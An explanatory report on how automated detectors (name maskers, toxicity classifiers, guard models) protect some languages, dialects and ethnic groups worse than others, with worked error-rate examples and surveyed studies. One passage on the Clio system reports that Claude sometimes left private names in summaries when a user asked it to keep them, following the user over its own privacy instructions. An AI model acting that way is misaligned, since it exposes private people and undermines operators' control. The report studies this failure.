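# Uneven Safety Protection When Automated Detectors Work Worse for Some Languages and Groups

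## What the detectors do and how their errors are counted

Automated detectors are programs that score or label text for abuse, other harmful content or personal names. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, run detectors over far more text than people could read, and usually act on the results without anyone checking each one. Detectors work better for some people than for others. A program that catches most abuse in English may miss much of it in Swahili, or mark a harmless sentence as abusive because it names an ethnic group. People whose language or dialect a detector handles badly, or whose names it fails to recognise, get less protection, more interference with their ordinary speech, or both.

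### Names, toxicity and harmful content

A name detector finds personal names in text, usually so that software can remove or mask them. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) noted that it can be used on AI training text. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a label such as "private person", and joins neighbouring labels into a span that a placeholder can replace. On a public test set, it found 98.04% of the personal details, and 94.04% of what it marked was correct. These figures combine names with other details, such as phone numbers, and are not broken down by the community the names come from. OpenAI warns that performance may vary across languages, scripts and naming conventions (a community's rules for the order, number and spelling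 of the parts of a name).

A toxicity classifier scores how abusive or offensive a text is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit has run since 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but the datasets and models that researchers built with its scores will remain in use.

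Guard models, a newer kind of detector, are language models trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy, which lists forbidden categories such as instructions for violence or encouragement of self-harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that covers 119 languages and dialects and adds a middle label, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ. Chinese and English make up almost half of the models' training examples, and the team used machine translation to produce examples in 15 other languages.

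### Where detectors act

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a neural network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it further on preferences or rewards. People or programs compare or score the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained on preferences. The language model being trained is called the policy.

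Developers first use detectors before pretraining, to score the text they have collected, remove what is flagged and mask names. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering with Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used it to clean training text. The model then trains without the text that was wrongly flagged and with whatever the detector missed.

During reward-based training, a detector can score the answers of the model being trained. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard this way, and in the simplest version an answer earned a reward only if Qwen3Guard labelled it safe.

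Once a model is in use, a detector can block what a user sends or what the model returns. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) calls the first check prompt classification and the second response classification. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model produces it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Researchers also use detectors to assess a model's safety, by reporting the share of its outputs that a detector flags. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective in this way. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a machine translation system for 1,600 languages, used a toxicity classifier to check whether translations into and out of 207 languages were more toxic than the originals. Its developers corrected for each language's typical score and set thresholds that about 5% of harmless sentence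 pairs would exceed. Flagging rates stayed below 1.5%. However, setting thresholds on harmless sentences controls only the rate of false alarms and does not show how much abuse the classifier would miss in each language. A classifier that recognised no abuse in some language could also have produced a low flagging rate there.

The same detector is often used in several of these positions at once. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when Perspective both filters the training text and grades the finished model, its errors go unnoticed at both stages, because the detector that made them also does the grading. They base this on documented practice and known biases, and did not train models to measure the size of the effect.

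### A thousand messages in each of two languages

Suppose a chat service runs the same detector over 1,000 messages in language A and 1,000 in language B. Speakers of each language have read its messages and agree that 100 of the 1,000 are harmful, so the base rate of harm is 10% in both languages. The detector gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks every message that scores above a threshold of 0.2. The counts below are invented.

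| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 60 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Harmless messages let through | 810 | 860 |
| Recall (harmful messages that are flagged) | 90% | 40% |
| Miss rate (harmful messages that are not) | 10% | 60% |
| False flag rate (harmless messages that are flagged) | 10% | 4.4% |
| Precision (flagged messages that are harmful) | 50% | 50% |
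| Accuracy (all messages handled correctly) | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy and precision are the same in both languages. An operator who looked only at those two figures would conclude that the detector served both languages equally well, although 60 of the 70 missed messages are in language B. The false flag rate even makes language B look better treated. The detector flags fewer messages in language B, 80 against 180 in language A. It makes 50 fewer false flags and 50 more misses there, which cancel out in the accuracy count.

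Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. If the service raised it to 0.5 in language A, the detector might flag 60 harmful and 20 harmless messages. The false flag rate would fall from 10% to 2.2%, and the miss rate would rise from 10% to 40%. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is also reported.

Language B might have 60 misses for two reasons. The first is that the detector's scores may run too low in that language. For example, 50 messages in each language might score about 0.1. If 5 of the 50 in language A are harmful, the score matches the actual frequency of harm, and the detector is well calibrated at that score. If 20 of the 50 in language B are harmful, harm is four times as frequent there at the same score. Researchers often summarize such mismatches in one number, the expected calibration error, by grouping texts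 with similar scores and averaging the gap between the scores and the actual frequency of harm.

Many detectors are badly calibrated even in their best language. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which no real forum resembles, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score are toxic. Researchers have nonetheless used 0.7 as a cut-off, often without reporting it. Most guard models write out a label rather than directly output a probability, so anyone who wants a score has to derive it.

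The other possibility is that the detector is worse at telling harmful from harmless messages in language B, whatever the threshold. AUC measures this ability. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages, there are 90,000 ways to pair a harmful message with a harmless one. If the harmful message scores higher in 85,500 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.95; guessing would give 0.5. If language B also has an AUC of 0.95, a lower threshold for that language could bring its miss rate down to language A's with a similar rate of false flags. If its AUC is 0.70, a lower threshold would catch more harmful messages but also block many more harmless ones.

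An AUC calculated within one language stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so it cannot show whether a detector scores that language higher overall than others. Borkan and colleagues therefore also calculate AUCs across groups, for instance by comparing one group's harmless texts with everyone else's harmful texts. A low AUC in this comparison means that the group's harmless texts score as high as the others' harmful ones, so a shared threshold will flag many of them.

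Real models have both faults together. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, on tasks that included content safety, in 14 languages. For each model they set the threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to the same items in other languages. In Tamil only 90.0% of accepted answers were correct, double the English error rate. On average across the other 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, while the models' confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably, with AUC falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. A separate Tamil threshold could restore 95% accuracy, but then the models accepted only 60% of answers, against 85% in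 English.

All of these counts depend on knowing the correct label for each text, and Borkan and colleagues note that it is not always known. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) compared detectors with native speakers on test sentences in eleven languages. Native French speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful. A high false flag rate on such sentences may therefore reflect disputed labels as much as detector faults.

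### Silenced or unprotected

Either kind of error can harm a group. Misses let through abuse aimed at its members or harmful text in its language, while false flags cause software to block its ordinary speech or delete that speech from training data. Name detectors make roughly similar errors. They can miss a name, which leaves a private person exposed, or mask a word that is not a name.

The same detector can flag harmless speech and miss abuse for the same population. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) tested Perspective on pairs of sentences that differed by a word or phrase. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while the same sentence with "Californian" scored 0.17. A sentence with a common Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. At a threshold of 0.7, a service would have blocked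 the harmless remark about Tamils and let the Hindi abuse through. These are chosen examples and give no error rate, but they show how both errors can arise from the words a classifier has and has not learned.

Failures of protection can do serious harm. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook that concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to keep its platform from being used to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases concern the company's moderation as a whole, so they don't show how much of the failure was due to detectors.

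### Equal error rates and their limits

The usual formal standard for equal treatment is equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced for decisions such as lending. Applied to a detector, it requires the same miss rate and the same false flag rate in every group:

P(flagged | harmful, group A) = P(flagged | harmful, group B)

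P(flagged | harmless, group A) = P(flagged | harmless, group B)

Languages A and B in the table fail the equality test on both lines. A perfect detector would always pass, and so would one that flagged nothing in any language, so equal error rates are worth having only if they are also low.

A detector that meets the standard can still have a larger share of wrong flags in one language than in another. Suppose a better detector has a 10% miss rate and a 10% false flag rate in both languages, but harm is rarer in language B, at 20 messages in 1,000. The detector flags 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 harmless messages. Only 18 of its 116 flags are correct, a precision of about 16%, compared with 50% in language A. Most people whose messages the service blocks in language B have done nothing wrong.

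Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the base rate, then for any detector:

false flag rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

When base rates differ, an imperfect detector cannot have the same precision, miss rate and false flag rate in both groups. With a base rate p of 2%, a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 10%, for example, the false flag rate has to be 1.8%. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and its maker had replied that its precision was the same for both. Both statements could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white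 defendants.

A well-calibrated score can still produce different error rates for different groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a threshold of 0.5, the false flag rates are 26.7% for the first group and 9.3% for the second, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%.

Some statisticians conclude that error rates are a poor test of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a false flag rate depends on how risk is distributed within a group, so it can differ between groups even when the predictions are good. Worse predictions can also lower it. In an example with criminal risk scores, the false flag rates of black and white defendants became equal once the scores for black defendants were barely better than chance (AUC 0.57).

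The objection is strongest against a false flag rate reported alone. For example, Sabadin and colleagues ran a list of offensive words over Hindi test sentences written in Latin letters, as many people type Hindi online. The list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script, so they matched nothing. The false flag rate was 0%, the lowest of the eleven languages, but the miss rate on hateful sentences without slurs was 100%.

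## Name detectors: whose names are recognised

Early name detectors looked words up in lists of names. Most current ones use neural networks trained on text with the names marked, and many products combine a network with lists and hand-written rules. All of these methods rely on assumptions about what names look like, which tend to fit common English names best.

### From a sentence to a placeholder

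OpenAI (2026) illustrates Privacy Filter with the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." The program gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label marks ordinary text. The other 32 cover eight kinds of personal detail, with four labels for each kind to show whether a token begins, continues or ends a span, or is a whole span by itself. The program should label "Ben" as the beginning of a private person's name and "Morgan" as its end. It then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so a name cannot end before it has begun. The masked sentence reads "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS".

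Errors can begin when text is split into tokens. Tokenisers usually keep frequent words whole and cut rare ones into pieces, so an unfamiliar name may reach the network as several fragments. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, describes a masking program in which one detector can return the fragment "##wick", the end of a longer word, which the program turns into "wick". If the detector recognises only the end of a name, the start stays in the text. Digits cause similar problems. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a review of Google search data anonymised under European Commission measures, found queries containing email addresses made of a first name, a surname and what looked like a birth year. The name detector probably missed these names because of the attached numbers.

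Fragmentation does not explain much of the difference between languages. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, counted how many tokens the program uses per word. Persian needed 1.65, close to English at 1.40, yet the program's score on Persian names was near zero. Bengali needed 2.42, the most of any language measured, yet the score on Bengali names was five times as high as on Persian ones. These are averages over all words, so fragmentation may still make rare names within a language harder to detect.

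The network also uses the surrounding words. "Hi, I'm" is a strong sign that a name follows, whereas a bare list of passengers provides almost no context. In a full name, a familiar surname helps the network identify an unfamiliar first name. That help is missing for people who go by one name, as many Indonesians do. Context matters most when the name is also an ordinary word, such as the Vietnamese name An, the Arabic name Said or the English names Faith and Prince.

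Capital letters are another strong clue in English. Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, put names into English sentences and then converted everything to lower case. The detectors' accuracy on the names fell to between 3% and 30%. Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Thai have no capitals, but detectors can still recognise names without them. Privacy Filter scored better on Hindi names than on Ukrainian ones, although Ukrainian has capitals.

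Lists of names fail in more mechanical ways. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, used a matching program that accepted only unaccented Latin letters, so it could never match a name beginning with a letter such as Ł. A second program in the study, which relied partly on a list of given names, missed 38% of the mentions that the first had matched, because the list lacked names such as Xander, Raimond and Leho. The researchers tried to extend the list automatically from their texts, but all 86 additions were wrong. Lists can also miss variant transliterations. A list with "Ahmed" and "Maryam" will not match "Ahmad" and "Mariam" unless the program tolerates small differences in spelling, which also makes it match more words that are not names.

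Detectors make errors in marking where long names start and end. Spanish speakers commonly have two surnames, Russians have a patronymic (a middle name formed from the father's first name), and many Malay names link a given name to the father's with *bin* or *binti*. If software masks only the first two words of "Siti Aminah binti Abdullah", her father's name is still visible. OpenAI says Privacy Filter may miss initials and names with many honorifics, and may also split a span of text or misplace its boundaries.

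Name order matters when software needs to tell the parts of a name apart, for instance to link a full name to a later mention of the surname alone. A program that takes the last word as the surname will be wrong about most Vietnamese names. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) therefore stated in its prompt to a language model that Vietnamese names run from family name to middle name to given name. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write test documents in 25 languages and label the given and family name inside every full name. The labelling worked well for simple pairs but less well for patronymics, compound surnames and names in other orders, so the test's labels are least reliable for some of the names that detectors find hardest.

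Masking causes further problems in languages where names change form. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) presents a program that masks names in Russian and English documents and then restores them. A Russian name's ending depends on its role in the sentence, so the program has to recognise that several forms belong to the same person. Earlier versions stored some surnames as forms of a first name, such as "Abramy" for "Abramov", and the program still restores some surnames with the wrong ending.

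### American names in English text, 2020 to 2023

The first systematic comparisons used names associated with American ethnic groups. Mishra and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, chose 123 first names for eight groups: Black, white, Hispanic and Muslim women and men. They put the names into sentence templates and into 289 sentences from news reports, then tested six English detectors on them. In the templates, the smaller of two models from spaCy, a popular open-source language library, recognised 77% of mentions of white men's names and 30% of mentions of Black women's. The larger spaCy model did best on white women's names (96%) and worst on Black men's (78%). Accuracy varied least between groups, from 81% to 93%, for a detector that built its representation of each word from the word's letters.

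Models recognised many of the non-white names less reliably than "Syedtiastephen", a name the researchers invented so that it would be new to every model. This suggests that some models had learned to associate the real names with labels other than "person". Models often labelled Jana and Santiago as places, for example. The researchers attributed part of the gap to training data. A widely used collection of 1996 Reuters news contained far more male than female names and more white than non-white names.

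In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three masking products rather than research models: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. They took 32 messages from real customer-service conversations and replaced the names with thousands of others. The new names came from American mortgage applications, New York City birth records and the members of Congress. For the first two sources, they assigned a name to a racial or ethnic group if more than 75% of the people with that name reported belonging to the group.

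Miss rates by system and group (%):

| Names | Group | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, set 1 | Black | 20.0 | 18.1 | 29.5 |
| | Hispanic | 28.4 | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| | White | 21.3 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Mortgage, set 2 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| | White | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| New York births | Asian or Pacific Islander | 21.3 | 43.6 | 22.0 |
| | Black | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
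| | Hispanic | 20.1 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| | White | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Congress (full names) | Asian or Pacific Islander | 23.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| | Black | 15.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| | Hispanic | 13.9 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| | White or other | 12.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The largest gap was in the second mortgage set, where Google missed Asian and Pacific Islander names nearly three times as often as white names. The researchers had matched the two groups on how common their names were, so popularity does not explain the gap. Google also missed 63% of the names given to Black girls in New York, against 25% of those given to white boys. Presidio showed fewer statistically significant differences than the commercial systems, but in the first mortgage set it missed Black names one and a half times as often as white names.

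No group fared worst in every test. Amazon's detector missed fewer Black than white names in the first mortgage set, but more in the New York data. A single figure for a product's "racial gap" would therefore depend heavily on whose names were tested.

Short names and names with other meanings account for some of the misses. The hardest names in the second mortgage set were nearly all two letters long, such as My, In, Do and So. The systems missed names that are also ordinary words 42% of the time, and other names 24% of the time. But even among names of the same length, Asian and Pacific Islander names usually did worse than Hispanic and white names. Miss rates also differed among names that are ordinary words. The systems missed Joy, associated with Asian Americans in the data, 60% less often than Blessing, associated with Black Americans.

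Hospital records are a stricter test, since American law requires hospitals to remove names before sharing records as de-identified data. For *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) took 100 real discharge notes, averaging nearly 13,000 characters, and filled them with names from 16 sets that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade. They ran nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes. Overall recall ranged from 63% for spaCy to 97% for flair, another open-source library.

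NeuroNER, which its developers had trained on clinical text, was one of the better tools overall and found 94% of names, but it had the widest racial gap. Its recall for the four racial groups differed from its average recall by a mean of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for flair. A rule-based tool called Philter had no measurable racial gap, but only 23% of what it marked as names were names. Across all nine tools, rare white names were easier to find than more popular Asian ones, and the two hardest full names in the test both began with "An".

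Xiao and colleagues then trained two of the tools further and found some direct evidence that the names in the training text affect whose names a detector finds. Both versions of the training used clinical notes and differed only in the names. With names drawn from all 16 sets, NeuroNER's recall rose from 95% to 98% and its average racial deviation fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. With only the most popular American names, recall fell to 86.5% and the deviation rose to 6.5 points. The test used different names from the training, so the tool had not memorised them.

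### Detectors in use in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests cover many more languages, but few of them compare groups within a language. They also tend to report the F1 score, which combines recall and precision in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a detector that either misses most names or marks mostly wrong words scores near 0.

Uppala ran Privacy Filter on 32 test sets in 14 languages. On person names in encyclopedic and news text, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.20 in Spanish and Bengali, 0.14 in Chinese, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also score low, as Italian (0.05) and Portuguese (0.07) did. Each non-Latin script had only one language in the test, so the results can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language. Uppala thinks the most likely cause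 is a lack of training text in some languages, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm this or rule it out.

These scores probably make the program look worse than it would in its intended use. OpenAI trained it to mark the names of private people, but the test counts every personal name, including those of public figures. The test also required the program to mark the first and last character of each name exactly. In English it found only 28% of the names, although 68% of what it marked was correct. But both problems apply in every language, so they do not explain why its Ukrainian score is about a fifteenth of its English score.

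Uppala found little difference between six western European languages on customer-support messages, which are closer to what the program was built for. Scores for all personal details together ran from 0.53 in Danish to 0.65 in Spanish, with English at 0.60. Presidio scored lower in each of the four languages where Uppala compared the two, even with a spaCy model for the right language. Presidio's default model is English, so masking French or German text requires another. Names can be much harder to detect than other details. In the English messages, Privacy Filter scored 0.39 on names and 0.98 on email addresses. In financial documents, though, it did better on names (0.80) than on email addresses (0.66).

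General-purpose language models now do better than most specialised detectors. Vats and colleagues tested five systems on 1,000 of their documents, 40 in each of 25 languages, and counted a personal detail as found if the system marked any part of it. Across 51 kinds of detail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1 0.60, ahead of Privacy Filter (0.51), the open model GLiNER (0.32) and Presidio (0.20). The two language models led in every language. Results were still weak for given names and family names when these were scored as separate items. Presidio found only 2% of partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last digits of an account number, while the language models found 78% and 84%.

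A test in Malaysia shows that masking tools can fail in opposite ways when the language changes. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, had a language model write conversations in Malaysian English and in Malay about invented people, with names that suited each person's ethnicity, gender and state. They masked the conversations with eight systems and asked a language model to work out who each person was. After Presidio's masking, the model identified 45% of the people in English and 40% in Malay. Presidio got the lower Malay figure by deleting much of the text. Its output scored 0.82 in English but only 0.17 in Malay on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text (1 means unchanged). Privacy Filter left the Malay text almost intact, with a score of 0.94, but the share of people identified rose from 39% in English to 63% in Malay.

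Claude Haiku 4.5, with either of two masking prompts, kept the figure between 23% and 29% in both languages. The test covered nine kinds of direct identifier, including names, phone numbers and tax numbers, so the results describe masking in general and not names alone. Chew and colleagues also note that language models cost more to run. A small, fast detector therefore remains attractive for masking very large collections of text.

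In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, recall for all types of personal details rose from 36% to 69% in Swedish over three phases of the work, but in Vietnamese it started at 41% and never passed 47%. Some less-resourced languages have no reliable name detector, so *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) had to use a general language model to find names in them.

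Language models also miss some kinds of names. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, disease syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One is the surname Adomite, which is close to the mineral adamite. They put each name into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, such as finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site. Twelve language models recognised between 59% and 87% of these names as people, while nearly all the models recognised at least 96% of popular American first names. GPT-5 recognised only 12% of the mineral-like names.

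Pham and colleagues chose these passages to be difficult, and people struggled with them too. When 204 volunteers were tested on names that the models often got wrong, they identified 66% of them as people. Newer models have also narrowed the gap, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash recognising 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names. The study shows that unusual names get less protection, but not who is most affected, because it does not compare ethnic groups.

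The same researchers tested Clio, a system in which Anthropic's Claude summarises users' conversations and is instructed to leave out private details. In simulated conversations, 3.9% of summaries contained the ambiguous name. When the user had asked the chatbot to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the share rose to 18.2%, because Claude sometimes followed the user's request instead of its own instructions. For popular names, the share was 7.6% with or without the request. Many of those leaks involved names that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia.

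### What a miss means for one person

A miss rate is an average over many mentions, but each miss exposes a particular person. If a name stays in a hospital note, anyone who reads the note learns whose illness it describes, even if the software masked every other name. Mansfield and colleagues mention identity theft and fraud among the possible harms. A name left in training data may also reappear in a model's answers. If a name detector is used as a penalty during training, the model could inherit its blind spots.

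A single missed mention can be enough to expose someone's name. If a detector misses 5% of mentions at random, a person named ten times in a document has a 40% chance that at least one mention survives, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. In practice misses are not random, because a detector that fails to recognise a name is likely to miss it repeatedly. The same 5% could mean that everyone has one mention in twenty exposed, or that one person in twenty has every mention exposed. Tests that report only a group average cannot distinguish these cases.

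Masking every name a detector finds, even if it finds them all, removes the most direct way to identify people, but they could still be identified from other details. Mansfield and colleagues recall the case of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified without a name by matching other details to a second data source.

### Templates and real text

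Most of these measurements come from templates or from text that a language model wrote. Templates isolate the effect of a name well, because two sentences can be identical except for the name. They are much less reliable for estimating how often a detector misses names in ordinary use.

Some features of the tests make the errors look larger. Many templates contain only a first name, while real documents often include a surname. In *Behind the Mask*, miss rates were much lower for the full names of members of Congress than for first names from the other sources. The average miss rate for a single template ranged from 6% to 100%, so a different selection of templates could have produced a very different total. Inserted names can also clash with the surrounding text. For example, Mishra and colleagues' method produced a sentence about a footballer called Syed who had managed Ireland for 93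 matches.

How researchers assign names to groups also affects what the gap means. Only about 20 of the 4,200 first names in the mortgage data passed the 75% threshold for Black Americans. Most Black Americans share their first names with other groups, and a detector cannot treat a shared name differently unless the context differs. The measured gap therefore describes people with distinctive names, and the average gap between Black and white Americans is probably smaller.

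Other features of the tests make the errors look smaller. Mishra and colleagues removed the accents from Hispanic names because the models recognised fewer of the accented forms. Templates usually spell names correctly, while people writing messages leave out capitals, make typing errors and switch languages mid-sentence. When a language model writes the test documents, it may produce names and phrasing that other language models recognise easily. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well results on their synthetic documents predict results on real ones.

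Real text is hard to use for this purpose because it contains the details that researchers need to protect. There are few public collections, and *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) describes them as too limited in scope to evaluate masking tools properly. One collection that Vats and colleagues considered covers only English legal documents. The Google search data is a rare record of failures outside the laboratory. *Anonymous in Name Only* found several thousand queries in the Spanish portion that still contained a first name and two surnames. The anonymisation rule let through names that were popular enough, although a popular name can belong to many private people.

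## Toxicity classifiers: dialect and identity words read as abuse

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, ask people (annotators) to label each one toxic or harmless, and train a program to predict the labels from the words. Whoever uses the classifier then sets the threshold for flagging. The classifier can flag harmless speech because annotators mislabelled similar speech, or because the words in it occur mostly in abusive text.

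Perspective once scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. In African American English, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, the second sentence is an ordinary and inoffensive way of saying the first. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) published these scores at the start of *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a study of how such gaps arise.

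### How annotators label African American English

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Annotators had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter does not record an author's race, so the researchers used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect. The program had learned which words are typical of Black and white neighbourhoods by combining census data with 60 million geotagged tweets.

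The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger). In the smaller collection, the correlation with the hate speech label was close to zero, so annotators seem to have taken the dialect for rudeness rather than hatred.

These correlations could also mean that the African American English tweets in the collections really were ruder. To test whether annotators' judgment played a part, the researchers had new people label 1,351 of the tweets. In a group that saw only the text, 42.5% of labels for African American English tweets marked the tweet as potentially offensive to someone. The figure fell to 33.1% in a group that also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% in a group asked to consider the author's likely race. All three groups labelled the same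 tweets, so a difference in content cannot explain the drop. This does not prove that the milder labels were right, however. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts much less offensive (correlation −0.51) and were slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated African American English as more offensive than liberals did. The same beliefs can therefore lead to both missed abuse and false flags, although the correlation was far stronger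 for anti-Black posts.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found posts in African American English.

On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of these annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of those who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of the work a pilot.

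Outsiders cannot trace how Perspective's own labels were produced. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires text to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true. Jigsaw has not documented who the annotators were. Researchers can therefore measure a dialect gap in the scores, but cannot tell whether it comes from the annotators, their instructions or the text they labeled.

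### Words that a classifier links to abuse

A classifier can learn a false association even when every label is correct. Early Jigsaw models gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test data were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was:

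P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

That is six times the average, so a program that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will predict the labels fairly well. Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* describes an audit of training data which found that most comments with identity terms were toxic and that annotators had labelled them correctly. The imbalance varies by word. In Dixon and colleagues' data, the same calculation gives 48% for "queer" and 19% for "Muslim".

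An experiment supported this explanation. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, then tested the retrained model on invented sentences that differed only in the identity term. The AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so more data alone did not explain the improvement. Slides from a talk published by Data Council include an example in which "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." received a toxicity score of 0.82.

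Classifiers can learn to treat a dialect as a sign of abuse in the same way. In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on both collections of tweets and tested them on tweets held back from training. The classifier trained on the smaller collection marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in white-aligned English, whose words are typical of white neighbourhoods. With the larger collection, the corresponding figures for the "abusive" label were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier made the opposite error more often on white-aligned tweets, labelling as harmless 7.9% of those that annotators had marked as offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% for African American English.

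Overall accuracy hid the problem, because the first classifier was correct on more of the African American English tweets (94.3%) than the white-aligned ones (87.5%). The 94.3% and the 46.3% can both be true only if at most about 12% of the African American English tweets had a label other than "offensive". A classifier trained on such data can be right most of the time by treating the dialect itself as offensive.

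The way researchers gathered the tweets helped create this imbalance. For the smaller collection, they searched Twitter for terms from a public list of hate speech. Some of these terms were common among speakers of African American English, so the search returned too many of their tweets, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

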